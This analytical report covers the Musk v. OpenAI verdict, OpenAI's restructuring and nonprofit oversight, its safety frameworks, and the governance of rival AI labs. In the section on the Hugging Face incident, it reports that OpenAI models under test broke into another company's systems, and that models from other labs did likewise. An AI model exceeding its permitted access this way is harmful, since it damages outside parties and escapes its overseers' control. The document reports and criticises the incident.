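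Documents in the case show that when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company in 2019, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. An OpenAI witness said the company's overall profit cap was "north of $250 billion".

The cap on Microsoft's returns was loosening over time. Microsoft could collect up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019. On the $10 billion it agreed to invest in January 2023, the limit was $60 billion, a much lower multiple, but it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, reaching about $370 billion after ten increases. The nonprofit therefore gave up less when OpenAI removed the cap in 2025 than the original cap would suggest.

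In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Altman was discussing a restructuring with Microsoft. Its aims included removing the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Charities may not serve private interests, so this looks like a plan to protect OpenAI's tax position as its business grew. OpenAI publicly justified its December 2024 plan mainly by its need for capital. The 2022 discussions suggest that OpenAI also had other reasons to end nonprofit control, and that it wanted to do so well before its spending neared its later scale.

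As early as March 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

OpenAI's best evidence was Musk's own conduct. During the founders' talks he proposed that OpenAI attach to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". By early 2018 he wanted control of OpenAI, either by merging it into Tesla or by holding a majority of a for-profit subsidiary. His co-founders refused, and he left the board that February. In February 2025, while asking the court to stop any for-profit conversion, he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor", according to Time (2026).

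Musk's proposals make it hard to believe he objected to a for-profit OpenAI in principle. They are a weaker defense of OpenAI, because a charity's purpose is meant to protect the public, regardless of what one donor wanted. They also show that the founders, including Musk, already had doubts about relying on donations in 2017.

The other main defence was that Musk's gifts carried no conditions. He gave through Y Combinator's charity, YC.org, and through funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which legally own the money donors give them but let donors advise on where it goes. His agreements with them described the gifts as unconditional and irrevocable. Musk said he had given his support on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence on each side to require a trial. The open-source condition fits poorly with the founding certificate, in which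 OpenAI promised to seek open sourcing only "when applicable".

In March 2025 the judge referred to more than $44 million in contributions from Musk, but in January 2026 she referred to about $38 million. The later figure is more reliable because she broke it down into payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, plus $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. Reports of how much he wanted back range from $134 billion (The Decoder, 2026) to $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Neither of the judge's two orders gives a total. In April 2026 Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, and that the court remove Altman from its board.

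### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors unanimously found in under two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, counted from when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have. He sued in August 2024, so the claim was too late if that happened before August 2021. The judge had applied a two-year limit to the unjust enrichment claim, which made its cut-off August 2022. Musk said he understood what had happened only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public.

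A lot of evidence suggested that Musk had known early on about OpenAI's change of direction. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him the capped-profit company's draft terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, though in March 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In Musk's favour, the judge had found no evidence that Altman told him the details of the profit cap or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved, but the jury evidently thought he had known enough.

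Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", and he is right that nobody ruled on the substance. The Decoder reported that the verdict form shows answers only on timing. The jury did not decide whether his gifts created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman breached it or enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft knowingly helped. Zico Kolter and Bret Taylor testified about how OpenAI is overseen now, but the jury did not rule on that either. A full verdict would still have left out much of the safety charge, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the trial's scope.

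Musk went on to say there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The verdict neither supports that charge nor clears them of it. It does undercut his claim that OpenAI hid its transformation from him, at least in outline. OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment in 2019, but an organisation can drift from its purpose even when it makes its changes public.

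Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and his lawyers were preparing to do so by 26 May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether they have filed. The appeal will be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding in this case, as quoted by The Ringer (2026). If Musk wins, another court may have to decide whether there was a trust; otherwise, that question will remain open.

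Musk's other disputes with OpenAI will not settle the charge of mission drift, because they concern competition and trade secrets. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that he won an order in July 2026 that could let his antitrust claims proceed. In June, a different judge dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

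## What OpenAI and other AI labs have done

OpenAI has operated under the restructuring agreements for a little over a year. In September, staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the most detailed review of its compliance for Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had fought the conversion. The reviewers therefore had little reason to be generous, but they examined 20 commitments and did not find that OpenAI had clearly broken any of them.

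| Reviewers' verdict, September 2026 | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Nonprofit control of the company; publishing the Charter |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the nonprofit; independent directors |
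| To be determined | 2 | A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board; the first annual report |

The reviewers presumed compliance where nothing public suggested otherwise, so on eight of the 20 commitments they had little evidence either way.

OpenAI has since met one of the two outstanding commitments. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, about seven weeks before the deadline. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

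OpenAI does not seem to have met the other commitment, to report yearly on the mission. As of early December 2026, OpenAI Group does not appear to have published its first report, though it might dispute exactly when the report is due. But a report is easy to produce and entirely within the company's control, and without one outsiders cannot check much of the rest.

### How well the nonprofit oversees the company

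The best evidence that oversight works comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked to delay a model "two times", that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

So the committee does use its power, but it is less clear how much pressure it can withstand, because nobody has made public which models it delayed, when or why. The committee dates from 2024, so the delays may have come before the restructuring. Either of Kolter's two delays could have been a week to finish a test or three months that lost the company a major customer, and only the longer kind would show that the committee can put safety ahead of revenue.

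Christiano's appointment is also a good sign. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A board that wanted to avoid criticism probably would not have appointed him. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard for the first anniversary of the agreements, says the appointment looks like public relations because it came amid an uproar over OpenAI's safety. That may be true, but he has a vote on the board whatever its motives were.

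Christiano has only one of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board. Nine of the directors also sit on the company's board, so Christiano and Kolter would need votes from four people who also have duties to shareholders to reach a majority of six. Christiano's seat on the committee probably matters more, because the committee can halt a release itself.

Some of the nine also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Citing a court filing, the *Report Card* reports that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that have dealt with OpenAI. The September reviewers asked OpenAI which of the company's directors it counts as independent, and by what standard.

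The committee also seems short of staff. Its members are part-time, and the reviewers found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support its oversight of the company. The Foundation's own announcements support that finding. In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* named people to run its work on disease, AI resilience and civil society, along with a finance chief and a director of operations. In August the Foundation advertised more than 20 jobs, and the jobs it described were in grants, recruitment and its charitable programmes. The company may be lending the committee staff, since the agreements require it to give the nonprofit people and resources for free, but the contract that governs this is secret.

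Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, did not help OpenAI's case at the trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He may have meant only that the nonprofit runs no laboratory, which is true. But the description was odd, because the agreements let the nonprofit's committee overrule the company on safety.

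### Safety teams and safety rules

The *Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but at least two of them closed before it. OpenAI shut the Superalignment team, which Jan Leike had co-led, and the AGI Readiness team in 2024. The other two are Mission Alignment and Preparedness, and the *Report Card*'s source for the full list is a careers website. A company can also close a team and continue its work by moving the people elsewhere. Still, the Preparedness team worked on the most dangerous things a model might do, and the *Report Card* dates its closure to just before OpenAI's most serious safety failure.

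The charge about safety rules has better support. OpenAI has used its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one weaker in several places:

- Under the older framework, OpenAI stops developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability in certain dangerous fields. The newer one leaves this out.
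- The older framework has outside experts test models and safeguards. In the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it releases.

The older framework remains in force, so OpenAI has not withdrawn these promises, but it faces penalties under SB 53 only if it breaks the newer one. A careful lawyer would advise any company to promise less in a document that a state can enforce. The difference between the two frameworks is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI means to abandon the promises it left out, though it does show which ones OpenAI was willing to make legally enforceable.

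OpenAI also let the older framework go out of date. It had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it for 17 months. It had also planned to update it before any model reached the critical level, because the framework listed no safeguards for that level. When OpenAI then decided that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyberattack capabilities, it had to work out the safeguards as it went. It did pause some of Astra's training and testing, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done.

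After the model's release, the watchdog group The Midas Project made a separate complaint that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Its staff had noticed suspicious activity in June and let the tests continue. It is still not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee.

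The agreements put the nonprofit in charge of decisions like these, about how to test a dangerous model and when to stop. The committee failed if it knew about the warning signs and did nothing. If nobody told it, its power to halt a release was of little use, because the harm came from a model OpenAI had not released.

Besides apologising, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, published a technical report in August and promised to update the Preparedness Framework. It slowed its training of new models while it added safeguards, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, including with independent audits. In November it began letting outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*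 sets out the terms. Most of these measures are voluntary, so OpenAI could drop them once public attention fades.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI and then sued. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about how strictly it supervised its tests. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet tested these allegations. Bonta is suing under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so he could win without a ruling on whether OpenAI kept the restructuring agreements. He also named the Foundation, which oversees the company, as a defendant.

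Other authorities are looking at how OpenAI treats its users. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that 42 state attorneys general were investigating user safety, data practices and child protection. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

### The Foundation's money

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, more than any other American charity, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. About $140.2 billion of that was equity in OpenAI Group, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion.

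The OpenAI Foundation's spending is far smaller than its assets but growing fast. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, as a first step towards the $25 billion it had earlier committed to curing diseases and AI resilience. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on 4 December, reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

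At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to fulfil. Critics point out that an American private foundation must pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on the Foundation's $167 billion. The rule does not apply to the Foundation because it is not legally a private foundation. It also had few staff and a stake that is hard to sell. The slow start is more awkward for OpenAI because Altman has said he expects the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, which would leave the Foundation little time to prepare society.

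The Foundation's wealth supports Taylor's defence of the restructuring, but it also makes the nonprofit's oversight harder. If halting a release cut OpenAI's share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its equity, many times what it now gives away in a year. Its directors would know this when deciding whether to halt a release, though they have a duty to do so if safety requires it.

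### The charges against Anthropic, Google and xAI

OpenAI's rivals have faced similar charges. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has been a public benefit corporation with a published safety policy for most of its history. In 2023 it promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

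That is a serious argument, but it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 Anthropic had stronger competitors and a much larger business to lose. Anthropic was more open about its change of policy than OpenAI, which said almost nothing about its stop-and-assist commitment, but Anthropic also retreated more clearly, because it withdrew the promise outright.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. The signatories may not agree on what Anthropic should do instead, but the contradiction they point to is real. Anthropic's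 defence is again that it can do more good at the front of the race than outside it. When OpenAI's leaders proposed that month that labs agree on limits to AI's abilities, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, though he criticised the suggested measure. Anthropic's response to such proposals will be a good test of whether it objects only to pausing alone.

Control of Anthropic is split between a trust and the company's seven co-founders. Fortune reported in October 2026, citing Anthropic's filing to go public, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they lack the OpenAI Foundation's incentive to protect the share price. But on almost everything else, a single share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they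 can do without losing that vote. Their voting power protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders but does little to stop the founders themselves from straying from the mission.

Google never adopted a special structure. It is part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company, and its AI principles were a voluntary policy. In 2018 it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025, which removed a limit on what it would sell. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the new principles by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

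The most awkward case for Musk is xAI, which he founded in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. That does not make his charge against OpenAI false, but it shows that the status alone guarantees little if the owners can remove it.

### Does legal structure change what companies do?

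| Company | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Commitment dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | The Foundation | Profit cap, 2025 |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | The trust chooses a majority | Unilateral pause, 2026 |
| Google | Part of an ordinary for-profit company | Alphabet's shareholders | Weapons and surveillance pledges, 2025 |
| xAI | Benefit corporation, then an ordinary company | Its owners | Benefit status, by 2024 |

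Each of these companies, whatever its legal form, dropped a commitment that limited what it could do or earn. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, studied the first three for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), she asked whether their different structures affected what they did. She concluded that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and choose money when it conflicts with their mission.

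She attributes this to the cost of AI. All three say their AI should benefit humanity, but training and running models takes so much capital that a company has to keep investors interested. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. In June, Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) described OpenAI as the third of three AI companies racing to list their shares.

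The safety record supports the same conclusion. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got into other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the worst. Meta is an ordinary company, Anthropic has its trust, and OpenAI has a nonprofit that can halt releases, but none of these arrangements prevented these incidents.

Lévesque's conclusion is too strong if it means that commercial interests always override safety. The Safety and Security Committee delayed two models, and OpenAI slowed its training after the July incident. An ordinary company might have done the same to protect its reputation, but in that case its commercial interests did not conflict with safety.

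Comparing three or four companies cannot show how much corporate structure matters in general. They compete for the same investors, staff and customers, so similar behaviour could mean either that structure has no effect or that competition mostly cancels its effect. Founders also choose the structure, and those who worry about safety are more likely to choose a trust or a nonprofit. Even if Anthropic did behave better than Google, the reason might be its founders rather than its structure. Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self avoids that problem, but its market changed as much as its structure did. In 2019 it had no product, and by 2025 it had hundreds of millions of users and several strong rivals.

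The sample also leaves out the most informative companies, any that refused outside investors to protect their mission. Such a company would probably have fallen behind and would not now be among the leading AI companies. OpenAI's founders faced that choice when they concluded that donations would not pay for AGI. A study of the leaders will therefore show that all of them gave way to the need for capital, partly because companies that refused have dropped out of the sample.
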